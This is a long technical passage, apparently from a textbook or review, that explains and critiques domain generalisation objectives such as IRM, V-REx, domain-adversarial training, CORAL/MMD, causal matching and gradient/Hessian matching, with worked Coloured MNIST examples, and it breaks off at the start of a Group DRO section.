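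With cross-entropy or squared error, the best classifier predicts the average label given the features, so the constraint requires this average, E[Y | Φ(X)], to be the same in every domain, at least for feature values that occur in all of them. On Coloured MNIST, colour violates the constraint because the best classifier would assign a probability of 0.9 to the label indicated by the colour in the first domain and 0.8 in the second. Using colour and shape together also violates it. Shape alone satisfies it, because the corresponding probability is 0.75 in both domains. A representation that discards everything also satisfies it, since the best prediction is then 0.5 in every domain, but IRM selects shape because shape has a lower risk (0.562 against 0.693).

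The constraint is hard to enforce because checking a single candidate Φ requires training an optimal classifier in every domain. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls the two-level problem generally infeasible. An alternative is to penalise the distance between w and each domain's best classifier, but Arjovsky and colleagues found that this distance can be discontinuous. Suppose the features are X₁ and c·X₂, where X₂ is the shortcut. As c shrinks, the weight that each domain's best classifier puts on the second feature grows like 1/c. The distance from the desired classifier, which ignores that feature, therefore goes to infinity as c approaches zero, then drops to zero at c = 0, so training cannot reach the right answer by gradually reducing the distance.

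The practical version, IRMv1, uses a gradient instead:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

- Rᵉ(Φ) is the ordinary risk in domain e. Φ is now the whole model, and its output is the final score.
- w is a dummy classifier, a single number that multiplies every score. It stays at 1 and training never changes it.
- The gradient measures how fast the risk in domain e would change if one multiplied all the scores by slightly more than 1. If it is zero, no small rescaling would improve the model in that domain.
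- λ sets how much the penalty counts. At λ = 0 only the sum of the risks is left.

The classifier w is fixed because training could otherwise shrink Φ and enlarge w by the same factor, which would reduce the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear models, every invariant predictor can be written with a single fixed number as its classifier. For non-linear models, the penalty is a weaker test than the original constraint.

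Small batches also inflate the penalty estimate on average, because the estimate squares a noisy gradient. For the shape predictor, the true gradient is zero, but batches of 100 examples would give an average squared gradient of about 0.002. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the gradients from two separate batches, whose independent errors cancel on average.

### Penalising differences in risk

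Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare the risks themselves. They assume that a new domain may differ from the training domains in the same way that those differ from each other, but by more. The risk of a fixed predictor is linear in the data distribution, so its risks in two training domains determine its risk anywhere on the line through them. On Coloured MNIST, the test domain lies on that line, because 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. The colour predictor has risks of 0.336 and 0.509 in the two training domains, so its test risk must be 8 × 0.509 − 7 × 0.336 = 1.72, which we can calculate without any test examples.

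One version of their method minimises the worst risk over all such extrapolations up to a chosen distance. They found a simpler version, V-REx, to be more stable and effective. With m training domains, and with the risks averaged, it is to

minimise (1/m) · Σₑ Rₑ + λ · Var(R₁, …, R_m).

A predictor whose risk is the same in every training domain also has that risk at every extrapolated point. To equalise the risks, V-REx may raise the risk in the easiest domain. Krueger and colleagues accept this increase for the sake of generalisation, since a model that stops using colour must do worse in training.

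### Both penalties on Coloured MNIST

The loss table in the previous section makes it possible to calculate both penalties by hand. With two labels, the gradient in IRMv1 is

E[s · (p − t)],

where s is the model's score for the first label, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the probability it assigns to that label, and t is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise.

The best colour predictor on the pooled data always assigns a probability of 0.85 to the label that the colour indicates, which corresponds to a score of 1.735 in favour of that label. Its IRMv1 gradient is 1.735 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in the first domain, where it should be more confident, and 1.735 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 in the second, where it should be less confident. The IRMv1 penalty is the average of the squared gradients, 0.0075. The V-REx penalty is the variance of the two risks, which lie 0.087 below and above their mean, so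 it is also 0.0075. The penalties are equal because the predictor's confidence is always 85%, which is also its average accuracy over the two domains. In each domain, its risk therefore differs from the mean risk by its score times the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, which is also the size of the IRMv1 gradient.

| Predictor | Mean training risk | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty | λ above which shape is better |
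|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Colour | 0.423 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 19 for either method |
| Both | 0.354 | 0.0033 | 0.0047 | 62 for IRMv1, 44 for V-REx |

These figures come from averaging both risks and penalties over the domains. Krueger and colleagues sum the risks instead, which doubles the risk term but not the variance, so the threshold for colour in their formula is about 37.

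The threshold of 19 comes from comparing only two predictors, but training can also produce any mixture of the two features. When λ is small, the best predictor that treats the two labels alike follows colour where the features disagree. It switches to shape at a λ of about 22 for IRMv1 and 24 for V-REx, but still gives colour some weight at any finite λ. This is because adding a small weight on colour to the shape predictor lowers the mean risk in proportion to the weight, but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square. The best weight on colour shrinks towards zero as λ grows.

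### Calibration in every domain

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the examples to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are positive. The colour predictor is calibrated on the pooled data, where its confidence and accuracy are both 85%, but it is underconfident in the first domain and overconfident in the second. The shape predictor is calibrated in both domains.

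*On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wald et al., 2021) proposes calibration in every training domain as a goal in its own right. This goal is closely related to the constraint in IRM. If one classifier is optimal in every domain for given features, its probabilities equal the label frequencies in every domain, so it is calibrated in all of them. The goal is attractive partly because developers can measure calibration on any trained model, whatever objective they used to train it.

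Calibration in a domain also implies that the IRMv1 gradient is zero there, because the average of p − t is zero at every score. A zero gradient doesn't imply calibration, because the gradient is a single weighted average of p − t over all the examples, so overconfidence at some scores can cancel underconfidence at others.

A predictor that always outputs 0.5 can be calibrated without being useful, so calibration needs to be combined with low risk. Calibration in the training domains also does not directly show how a model will perform in new ones, because the model may rely on a combination of shortcuts that happens to work equally well in all the training domains.

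### When some domains are noisier than others

V-REx assumes that a good predictor has about the same risk in every domain. This fails if the labels are harder to predict in some domains than in others. In the original version of the example X₁ → Y → X₂, the noise in Y has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Predicting Y from its cause X₁ gives squared errors of 10 and 20, whose variance across domains is 25. The best pooled predictor from both variables puts most of its weight on the shortcut X₂, and its errors are 0.92 and 0.96, whose variance is about 0.0004. The pooled predictor therefore has a lower V-REx objective at every λ, because its mean risk and penalty are both lower.

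IRMv1 does better here. The average of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both domains, so the penalty is zero for the causal predictor and about 0.34 for the shortcut predictor. The causal predictor therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective once λ exceeds about 41. ICP would reject X₁, because ICP requires the errors to have the same distribution in every domain.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish a domain that the model has underfitted from one that is inherently noisy, and that it can force the model to predict equally badly everywhere. In their experiments, it performed poorly on linear tasks where the noise differed between domains. But V-REx has an advantage under covariate shift. If only the inputs change, every predictor that fits P(Y | X) is already invariant, so IRM adds nothing to plain training, while V-REx still gives more weight to the domain where the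 model does worst.

In classification, IRM's advantage under unequal noise largely disappears. Suppose that one hospital mislabels 10% of its scans and another 25%. Even a perfect reading of the scan then agrees with the label 90% of the time in one hospital and 75% in the other. The average label given the stable feature is no longer the same, so the stable feature fails the test that IRM applies too. (In regression, symmetric noise leaves the average of Y unchanged, but flipping a label between two classes does not.)

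### How many domains are needed

These methods can recognise a shortcut only if its relation to the label differs between the training domains, and images contain many possible shortcuts. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear regression in which the observed variables are a linear mixture of stable and shortcut features. With d observed variables and a representation of rank r (roughly the number of separate features it keeps), invariance across about d − r + d/r sufficiently different training domains implies invariance everywhere. For 20 observed variables, that is 12 domains if the representation keeps 10 features and 39 if it keeps only one. Krueger and colleagues have a similar result for V-REx, which requires three different interventions on every input variable. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic, because two domains were often enough in their experiments.

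Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that nothing in the objective forces the representation to have a high rank, so the theorem does not say what the solution of IRM will be. They give an exact answer for a classification model in which the label y is +1 or −1. The stable features have mean y·μ_c, and both μ_c and the noise are the same in every domain. There are d_e shortcut features, with mean y·μ_e, where μ_e differs from domain to domain. The observed input is a function of all the features, which could in principle be recovered from it. If this function is linear and some mild conditions hold, the best invariant predictor is the optimum of IRM if and only if the number of training domains exceeds d_e.

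Their proof that fewer domains don't suffice works by combining shortcuts, and a small example shows how. Take two training domains and two shortcut features, with noise of variance 1:

- In the first domain, the mean of the first shortcut is y and the mean of the second is 0.
- In the second domain, the mean of the first shortcut is 0 and the mean of the second is y.

Each shortcut predicts y in only one domain, so each is visibly unstable, but their sum has mean y and variance 2 in both domains. A classifier that uses only the sum is right 76% of the time in each domain, and no other classifier that uses only the sum does better in either. If both shortcuts have mean −y in a new domain, the same classifier is right 8% of the time.

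The sum passes every test in this section because its relation to the label is identical in the two training domains, which makes the gradient penalty zero, the risks equal and the model calibrated. The sum uses no stable features, yet it has a lower error rate than the best invariant predictor if the stable features alone give an accuracy below 76%. In a third domain with different means, the sum would usually have a different relation to the label. In general, ruling out every such combination requires more training domains than shortcut dimensions.

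Rosenfeld and colleagues expect high-dimensional data to have far more shortcut dimensions than training domains. If so, a dataset of scans from a handful of hospitals would have far too few domains, though nobody knows how many independent shortcuts such scans contain. The theorem also covers every combination that the objective permits, including those with only a slight advantage. Two domains suffice on Coloured MNIST, which is consistent with this result because that dataset has a single shortcut.

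### Non-linear representations

With a neural network, even many domains may not help. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each additional domain would rule out some non-invariant representations, as it does in the linear case, but could not prove it. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRMv1 can have a nearly perfect solution that is invariant only close to the training data.

The construction starts with a ball around the typical shortcut features of each training domain. Inside the balls, the representation returns only the stable features, so the predictor is the ideal one. Outside them, it returns all the features, and the predictor behaves like one trained with ERM. Because high-dimensional noise concentrates at a nearly fixed distance from its mean, almost no training example falls outside the balls. With 100 shortcut dimensions and moderately large balls, the bound on this fraction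 is about 4 in a million, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. The IRMv1 penalty is therefore tiny too. In a sufficiently different test domain, nearly every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor relies on the shortcuts. If the shortcuts' relation to the label is strongly reversed there, almost all the predictor's answers are wrong.

The same construction applies to V-REx and similar objectives. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that these methods generalise only if the training domains roughly cover the possible domains, in which case ERM would do about as well.

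This theorem proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training finds it. A network would have to learn a sharp boundary around regions that contain almost all its data, and doing so would reduce the loss on very few examples. Gradient descent may well find a smoother function that ignores the shortcuts everywhere. The theorem still shows that a low objective value is not evidence of invariance far from the training data. Any guarantee of invariance there must come from an assumption about the network or how it is trained.

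### Predictors that pass without being invariant

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether the two terms of IRMv1 together rule out every non-invariant predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) showed that they do not, using problems almost as simple as Coloured MNIST. The calculation is short with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

Let the label y, the shape and the colour each be +1 or −1, and consider predictors of the form f = a·shape + b·colour. Write c for the average of shape × y, which is 0.8 if shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and k for the average of colour × y, which varies between domains. The IRMv1 gradient is zero if

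a² + b² + 2abck − ac − bk = 0.

For this to hold at two different values of k, the terms with k and the terms without it must each sum to zero, which gives b·(2ac − 1) = 0 and a² + b² = ac. One solution is b = 0 and a = c, the shape predictor. But a = 1/(2c) also satisfies the first equation, and the second then gives b² = 1/2 − 1/(4c²), so b is real and nonzero whenever shape agrees with the label more than about 85.4% of the time.

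With c = 0.8, the unwanted predictor is f = 0.625·shape + 0.331·colour. Suppose that colour is again right 90% and 80% of the time in training and 10% in the test domain:

| Predictor | Squared error, first training domain | Squared error, second training domain | Squared error, test domain | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Shape and colour | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0 |

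The second predictor therefore has a lower IRMv1 loss at every λ. Collecting more domains with other colour frequencies would not help, because the equations hold for every k. The second predictor still follows shape whenever the two features disagree, so its accuracy remains 90%. But its confidence suffers, and its squared error in the test domain is closer to that of plain least squares (0.85) than to that of the shape predictor (0.36).

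The predictor passes because the weighted average of its errors is zero. In the first domain, it predicts 0.956 when shape and colour agree on +1, where the average label is 0.976. When shape indicates +1 and colour −1, it predicts 0.294, although the average label is 0. The first prediction is slightly too low on many examples, and the second is much too high on a few, so the errors cancel. Checking calibration at each score would have detected them. On Coloured MNIST, the benchmark on which IRMv1 was introduced, shape is right only 75% of the time. This is below the threshold, so the shape predictor and the zero predictor are the only two of this form that pass, and the benchmark doesn't reveal the weakness.

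### Attempts to repair invariant training

Some of the replies change the objective. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) adds an information bottleneck, which penalises the amount of information in the representation. In the hair-colour task from the previous section, the hair alone determines the label. A representation that keeps both hair and gender satisfies the IRM constraint, because the average label given both is the same in every domain, but the classifier on top of it may still use gender. The penalty favours a representation that keeps only the information needed to predict the label. Suitable training data is still necessary. According to *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025), the 2021 paper also showed that generalisation is impossible even in a simple linear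 setting unless the stable features in the new domain take values that also occurred in training.

Others address training itself. A large network can memorise its training examples, and the risk and the gradient are then close to zero in every domain whatever features the network uses, so both penalties have almost no effect. If every example has a margin of 10, the IRMv1 penalty is about 0.0000002. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) tries to reduce this overfitting by computing the penalty over a distribution of classifiers instead of just one. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) treats the risk and the penalties as competing goals and looks for a good compromise between them, instead of relying on a single hand-picked λ. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) replaces the two-level problem with a game in which a separate classifier is trained for each domain and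 the model uses their average. Better optimisation helps if training has missed the optimum of the objective, but not if the optimum itself uses shortcuts, as in the example with two shortcuts and two domains.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* tries to address the lack of a guarantee in the non-linear case by first recovering the hidden variables that generated the data and then identifying which of them cause the label. The method requires assumptions about how those variables are distributed, and these are hard to check on photographs. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends IRM to data without labels.

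Vuong and colleagues study more generally what any method needs to generalise from a few domains. One of their sufficient conditions is that the training domains together contain every combination of stable and shortcut features. A predictor that is optimal in all of those domains is then also optimal in new ones, whichever objective was used to train it, but nobody can verify the condition with only a few domains. They also give two necessary conditions. The predictor must be optimal in every training domain, and its representation must keep all of the input's information about the stable features. They argue that existing invariance objectives can violate these conditions, for example by discarding a stable feature that looked unstable in the few domains available.

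Their analysis assumes that the label depends only on the stable features, and that the shortcuts add nothing once those are known. Coloured MNIST violates this assumption because colour carries extra information about the flipped labels, so no single predictor is optimal in both training domains. The assumption fits tasks such as recognising animals, where a clear view of the animal determines the label. In those tasks, a model that has fully learned the stable features gains nothing from the shortcut, and an objective that removes too much can do more harm than one that removes too little.

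## Objectives that make features or gradients alike across domains

Feature alignment compares the features from each domain, whereas the objectives in the previous section compare how well a predictor fits each domain. If the features of scans from two hospitals have the same distribution, a classifier that uses only those features can't tell which hospital a scan came from, so one might hope that a low error in the first hospital carries over to the second.

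Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, base this hope on a theorem about domain adaptation. Without the terms for finite samples, it is

error in the new domain ≤ error in the training domain + distance between the domains + β.

The distance is small if no classifier of the chosen type can tell the two domains' inputs apart. One can estimate it by training a classifier to predict the domain. If this classifier has error rate ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 at chance level and 2 if the classifier is always right. The last term, β, is the lowest total error a single classifier can reach on the two domains.

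The theorem assumes that unlabelled data from the new domain are available. In domain generalisation they are not, so developers align the training domains with each other and hope that the new domain's features will match too.

### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin and colleagues train three networks together: a representation Φ that computes features, a label predictor w and a domain classifier g, which predicts the domain from the features. The objective is to

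minimise over Φ and w, and maximise over g: E[label loss] − λ · E[domain loss].

Both losses are cross-entropies. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the features of a batch, then the label loss and the domain loss.
2. Change w to lower the label loss.
3. Change g to lower the domain loss.
4. Change Φ to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

A gradient reversal layer between Φ and g lets standard software do all this in one pass. The layer passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation, so the update that improves g also pushes Φ toward features on which g does worse.

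The decomposition of cross-entropy in the second section implies that the lowest domain loss g can reach is the uncertainty about the domain that remains once the features are known. With two equally large domains, this minimum is at most log 2, or about 0.693, and equals log 2 only if the features contain no information about the domain. A measured loss near 0.693 is weaker evidence of alignment than a minimum of 0.693, because g may be a poor classifier.

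In a small test, Ganin and colleagues used labelled points in two interleaved half-moons as the training domain and unlabelled points from a copy rotated by 35° as the new domain. A plain network misclassified some of the rotated points, but the domain-adversarial network classified both sets perfectly.

### CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy

A developer can avoid training a second network by penalising a fixed measure of the difference between feature distributions. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare covariances, which describe how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With d features and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ in the two domains, the CORAL loss is

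‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose that two features have variance 1 in both domains, but their covariance is 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. The matrices differ by 1 in two entries, so the loss is 2/16 = 0.125.

Developers add λ times the CORAL loss to the label loss. Sun and Saenko warn that minimising the CORAL loss alone could map every input to the same point, which would make the loss zero and the features useless. They chose λ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training.

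Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect any difference between two distributions. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two feature vectors are. The squared MMD is

average of k within domain 1 + average of k within domain 2 − 2 · average of k between the domains.

*Learning Compact Features via In-Training Representation Alignment* (2022) gives the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ) as a typical choice. With this kernel and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

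How well the MMD detects a difference between domains depends on the kernel. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one domain and always 0 in the other. With a linear kernel, k(x, y) = x·y, the MMD is zero because it compares only the means. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) attributes the limited power of an early method to this weakness of its linear kernel. A Gaussian kernel gives an MMD of 0.88 with σ = 1 but only 0.02 with σ = 100, because all pairs of points then have nearly the same kernel value. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) combines several kernels to reduce the dependence on any single one.

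### Features can match while labels do not

None of these penalties uses the labels, so they can fail to penalise a shortcut. In Coloured MNIST, half the digits are red in every domain, including the test domain, so a representation that keeps only colour has an alignment penalty of zero. A representation that keeps only shape also has a penalty of zero, but colour gives a lower training loss (0.423 against 0.562), so the objective is lower for colour at every λ. Adding unlabelled images from the test domain would not change this.

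Alignment can also destroy a good classifier. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct an example with a single input x:

- In the training domain, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is positive above −0.5.
- In the new domain, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is positive below 1.5.

The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" is always right in both domains. Shifting the training inputs up by 1 and the new inputs down by 1 aligns them perfectly, since both are then uniform between 0 and 1. But the positive examples now lie above 0.5 in the training domain and below 0.5 in the new one. Any rule is therefore wrong at each point in exactly one of the two domains, so its error rates sum to 100%, and a classifier with no errors in the training domain is always wrong in the new one. The theorem still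 holds because the shift has raised β from 0 to 1, but a developer without labels from the new domain can't measure β.

If both domains were training domains, the label loss would expose the conflict. Domain generalisation is safer in this respect, but only for the domains the developer already has.

### When label frequencies differ

Suppose that 20% of patients in one hospital and 60% in another are sick, and that the scans clearly show who has the disease. Training without alignment could then produce a classifier that labels every scan correctly. Exact alignment makes this impossible, because if the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, the classifier must mark the same share of patients as positive in both.

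The error rate in a hospital is at least the gap between the true and the predicted share of positives. For example, if 60% of patients are sick and the classifier marks only 20% as positive, it must miss at least 40% of all patients. The two error rates therefore sum to at least

|0.2 − q| + |0.6 − q| ≥ 0.4,

or 40 percentage points, and at least one hospital has an error rate of 20% or more. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this for demographic groups instead of hospitals, but the argument is the same.

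The outcome is worse if sick patients look the same in both hospitals and healthy patients do too. Let A be the distribution of the features among the sick and B among the healthy. Exact alignment requires 0.2A + 0.8B = 0.6A + 0.4B, which implies A = B. The features then contain no information about the disease. The best classifier calls everyone healthy, and its error rates of 20% and 60% sum to 80 points.

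In practice, alignment is only approximate. If the predicted shares of positives differ by t between the hospitals, the errors sum to at least 0.4 − t, so a small λ may do little harm. Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in domain-adversarial training on three sets of digit images with different label frequencies. Accuracy in the new domain rose during the first few iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in appearance, so aligning the wrong digits with each other could have contributed to it.

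### Aligning features within each label

The usual fix is conditional alignment, which aligns features separately for each label, so that sick patients in one hospital have the same feature distribution as sick patients in another. The developer sums the CORAL or MMD penalties computed within each label, or gives the domain classifier the label as an extra input. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls alignment that ignores labels fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ. Conditional alignment is harder in domain adaptation, where the new domain's labels are missing, than in domain generalisation, where every training domain has labels.

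This solves both of the problems above. A feature that equals the diagnosis passes, because it is 1 for every sick patient and 0 for every healthy one in both hospitals. In Coloured MNIST, colour fails and shape passes, because only colour's agreement with the label differs between the training domains.

But the repair assumes that the stable feature has the same distribution within each label. In *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. The label is positive if a hidden stable quantity c is at least 0, and the model sees x₁ = c + α and x₂ = α, where α is fixed within each domain. For instance, c could be how far a blood value lies above the threshold for a disease, α a laboratory's measurement offset, and x₂ that laboratory's reading for a blank sample.

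| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset α | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| c, positive examples | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| c, negative examples | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| x₁, positive examples | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁, negative examples | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

All the distributions are uniform. The higher offset in the second domain exactly cancels its patients' lower values of c, so x₁ has the same distribution in both domains within each label. The rule "positive if x₁ is at least 1.5" classifies every training example correctly. In the test domain, it is correct for every negative example but only for the quarter of positive examples with x₁ above 1.5. If the labels are equally common, its accuracy is 62.5%. Other thresholds that separate the training data give accuracies between 50% and 75%.

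The correct feature is x₁ − x₂, which equals c and classifies every example correctly in all three domains. It violates the alignment condition because the positive examples' values of c range from 1 to 3 in one training domain and from 0 to 2 in the other. Plain training and IRM can't distinguish x₁ from x₁ − x₂, since both features classify the training data perfectly, but unlike conditional alignment they don't penalise the correct feature.

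Such variation within a label is common. Hospitals differ in how advanced their patients' disease is, and people write the digit 7 in different ways.

### Matching examples of the same object

Mahajan and colleagues propose to compare individual examples instead of distributions. They define an object as a set of inputs with the same causal features, such as photographs of one person from several angles. The features should then be the same for all inputs that come from the same object. With Rₑ for the risk in domain e, their objective is to

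minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) + λ · Σ distance(Φ(x), Φ(x′)),

where the second sum runs over pairs of inputs x and x′ from different domains that share an object.

In the example above, two inputs share an object if they have the same c. A patient with c = 1.5 appears as (2.5, 1) in the first training domain and as (3.5, 2) in the second. The feature x₁ differs by 1 between them, while x₁ − x₂ is 1.5 in both. Any linear feature a·x₁ + b·x₂ differs by a + b, so the penalty is zero only if the feature is a multiple of x₁ − x₂. The label loss is still needed because constant features would also make the penalty zero.

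Matching also has the advantage that its penalty stays informative once a network has memorised its training labels, when the IRM penalty almost vanishes. This is because the network can give two inputs the same label with near certainty and still give them different features. Mahajan and colleagues observed this in training on rotated digits and rotated images of clothing.

Finding the pairs is difficult. Developers can create some by rotating or recolouring images, but that covers only the changes they thought of. For other data, Mahajan and colleagues developed MatchDG. It first pairs random examples that have the same label but come from different domains. It then trains a representation that brings paired examples closer together than examples with different labels, and regularly replaces each partner with the nearest example that has the same label. Finally, it trains a classifier with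 the matching penalty on the resulting pairs.

MatchDG assumes that examples with the same label have more similar causal features than examples with different labels. This is plausible, but it doesn't ensure that an example's nearest neighbour shows the same object. On rotated digits, where the true pairs are known, 29% of the matches were correct, compared with 16% for features from plain training. On rotated images of clothing, the figures were 18% and 2%. MatchDG therefore roughly approximates the objective with known objects.

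Mahajan and colleagues also tested a case where the stable feature had a similar distribution in both training domains, so the problem in the table should not arise. The shortcut was a simple linear feature and the stable feature consisted of bands, as in the datasets of Shah and colleagues. In the test domain, plain training reached 58% accuracy, the three conditional alignment methods reached 56% to 65%, and matching with known pairs reached 78%. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the simpler feature first, then kept it by shifting its distribution to satisfy the alignment penalty.

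### Why the causal direction matters

Aligning features within each label is not always better than aligning them overall. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) starts from a condition on individual examples. Let Z be an attribute that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been with Z set to z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

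f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Nobody observes both versions of a natural example, so the paper derives patterns that an invariant predictor must produce in ordinary data and penalises deviations from them. The right pattern depends on the causal graph.

Suppose a disease affects how a scan looks, and Z is the brand of scanner. One brand is more common in hospitals with sicker patients, but otherwise the brand has nothing to do with the disease. A predictor that ignores the brand will still give positive results more often on that brand's scans, because more of those patients are sick. Among patients with the same diagnosis, its outputs have the same distribution for both brands, so the penalty should compare outputs within each label.

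Now suppose the input causes the label. Teachers grade essays on their content, and Z is whether an essay is typed or handwritten. Pupils write equally well in both formats, but typed essays come from schools with more generous teachers. A predictor that uses only the content has the same distribution of outputs for typed and handwritten essays overall. But among essays with an A, the typed ones have weaker content on average. Comparing outputs within each grade would penalise this correct predictor, so the penalty should compare outputs across all essays, regardless of label.

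The right pattern also depends on how the association arose. If it had arisen because someone selected essays by both grade and format, the outputs would match within each grade but not overall. A predictor can also produce the right pattern without being invariant for every example, so the paper claims only partial invariance for models trained this way.

### Matching gradients and Hessians

The domains can also be compared by how they would change the classifier. Fix the features and let gᵢ be the gradient of the risk Rᵢ in domain i with respect to the classifier's weights. With m domains and an average gradient ḡ, gradient matching is to

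minimise (1/m) · Σ Rᵢ + λ · (1/m) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖².

If the penalty is small, a step that improves the classifier in one domain improves it about equally in the others. There is a close link to IRMv1, because

(1/m) · Σ ‖gᵢ‖² = ‖ḡ‖² + (1/m) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖².

The left side is the IRMv1 penalty, taken over all the classifier's weights instead of a single scale factor. At a minimum of the pooled risk, ḡ is zero, so the two penalties are equal. For the colour predictor on Coloured MNIST, with the scale factor as the only weight, both penalties are 0.0075.

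Hessian matching replaces the gradients in the penalty with Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives. The Hessian describes how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. For example, a weight might have the same best value in two domains, but a second derivative of 2 in the first and 6 in the second. An error of 0.1 in the weight then raises the loss by 0.01 in the first domain and 0.03 in the second.

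*Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) brings these methods into one theory. It classes Fish (2021) as gradient matching, Fishr (2022) as Hessian matching that uses only the diagonal of the matrix, and CORAL as approximate Hessian matching. The reason for classing CORAL this way is clearest with squared error, where the Hessian for a feature vector z is 2·E[zzᵀ]. If the features have mean zero, this is twice their covariance matrix, so matching Hessians is the same as matching covariances.

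With cross-entropy and two labels, the Hessian is E[p(1 − p)·zzᵀ], where p is the predicted probability, so examples on which the model is nearly certain contribute almost nothing. The penalty is therefore almost zero for an accurate and confident classifier, even if 20% of patients are sick in one hospital and 60% in another, which is an advantage over CORAL. But it is also almost zero for a network that has memorised its training labels, as is the IRM penalty.

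The main theorem concerns the excess loss of a classifier, which is its loss in a domain minus the lowest loss possible there. Consider all classifiers whose excess loss is at most ε in every training domain. If one classifier is optimal in all those domains, then the excess loss in the new domain can exceed that in the training data by at most about

(ε/ν) · max ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖,

where the maximum is over pairs of training domains, the Hessians are those at the shared optimum, and ν is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. The approximation ignores terms that are small when ε is small. If no shared optimum exists, the bound also contains the size of the gradients and the differences between the domains' excess losses. Chen and colleagues use this to explain the three approaches: IRMv1 reduces the gradients, gradient matching reduces the differences between them, and Hessian matching reduces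 the differences in curvature. Their own method penalises differences in both gradients and Hessians.

The theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex in the classifier's weights. This holds for cross-entropy with a penalty on the squared weights if the features are fixed, but not for a whole neural network that is still learning its features.

The more restrictive assumption is that the new domain is a mixture of the training domains. Chen and colleagues defend it by noting that a mixture of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. But that approximation requires choosing many components freely, and a developer has only the few domains in the dataset. In Coloured MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time in every mixture of the training domains, so the theorem doesn't cover the test domain, where the figure is 10%. The mixture assumption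 also gives a simpler bound. Any fixed model's loss on a mixture is a weighted average of its losses in the training domains, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

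## Objectives that minimise the worst-case loss

A developer who expects deployment data to be a mixture of the training domains, in unknown proportions, can use the bound at the end of the previous section and minimise the largest loss in any training domain instead of the average. This is an example of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which in general means to

minimise over f the largest risk R_Q(f) over all distributions Q in a set 𝒬,

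where R_Q(f) is the risk of model f under Q. The developer chooses 𝒬, ideally so that it contains every distribution the model will meet, and this choice determines the method:

| Distributions in the set | What the developer minimises | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The pooled training distribution alone | Average loss | ERM |
| All mixtures of chosen groups or domains | Largest loss in any of them | Group DRO |
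| All subpopulations that contain at least a share α of the data | Average loss on the worst-predicted share α | Conditional value-at-risk |
| Shifts like those between the training domains, up to a chosen size | Error within domains plus a multiple of the error between them | Anchor regression |

A larger set of distributions protects against more changes but usually lowers average accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that a very general set, such as all distributions within some distance of the training distribution, can produce overly pessimistic models because training optimises for implausible cases. They restrict the set using the developer's existing knowledge of likely shortcuts.

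### Group DRO

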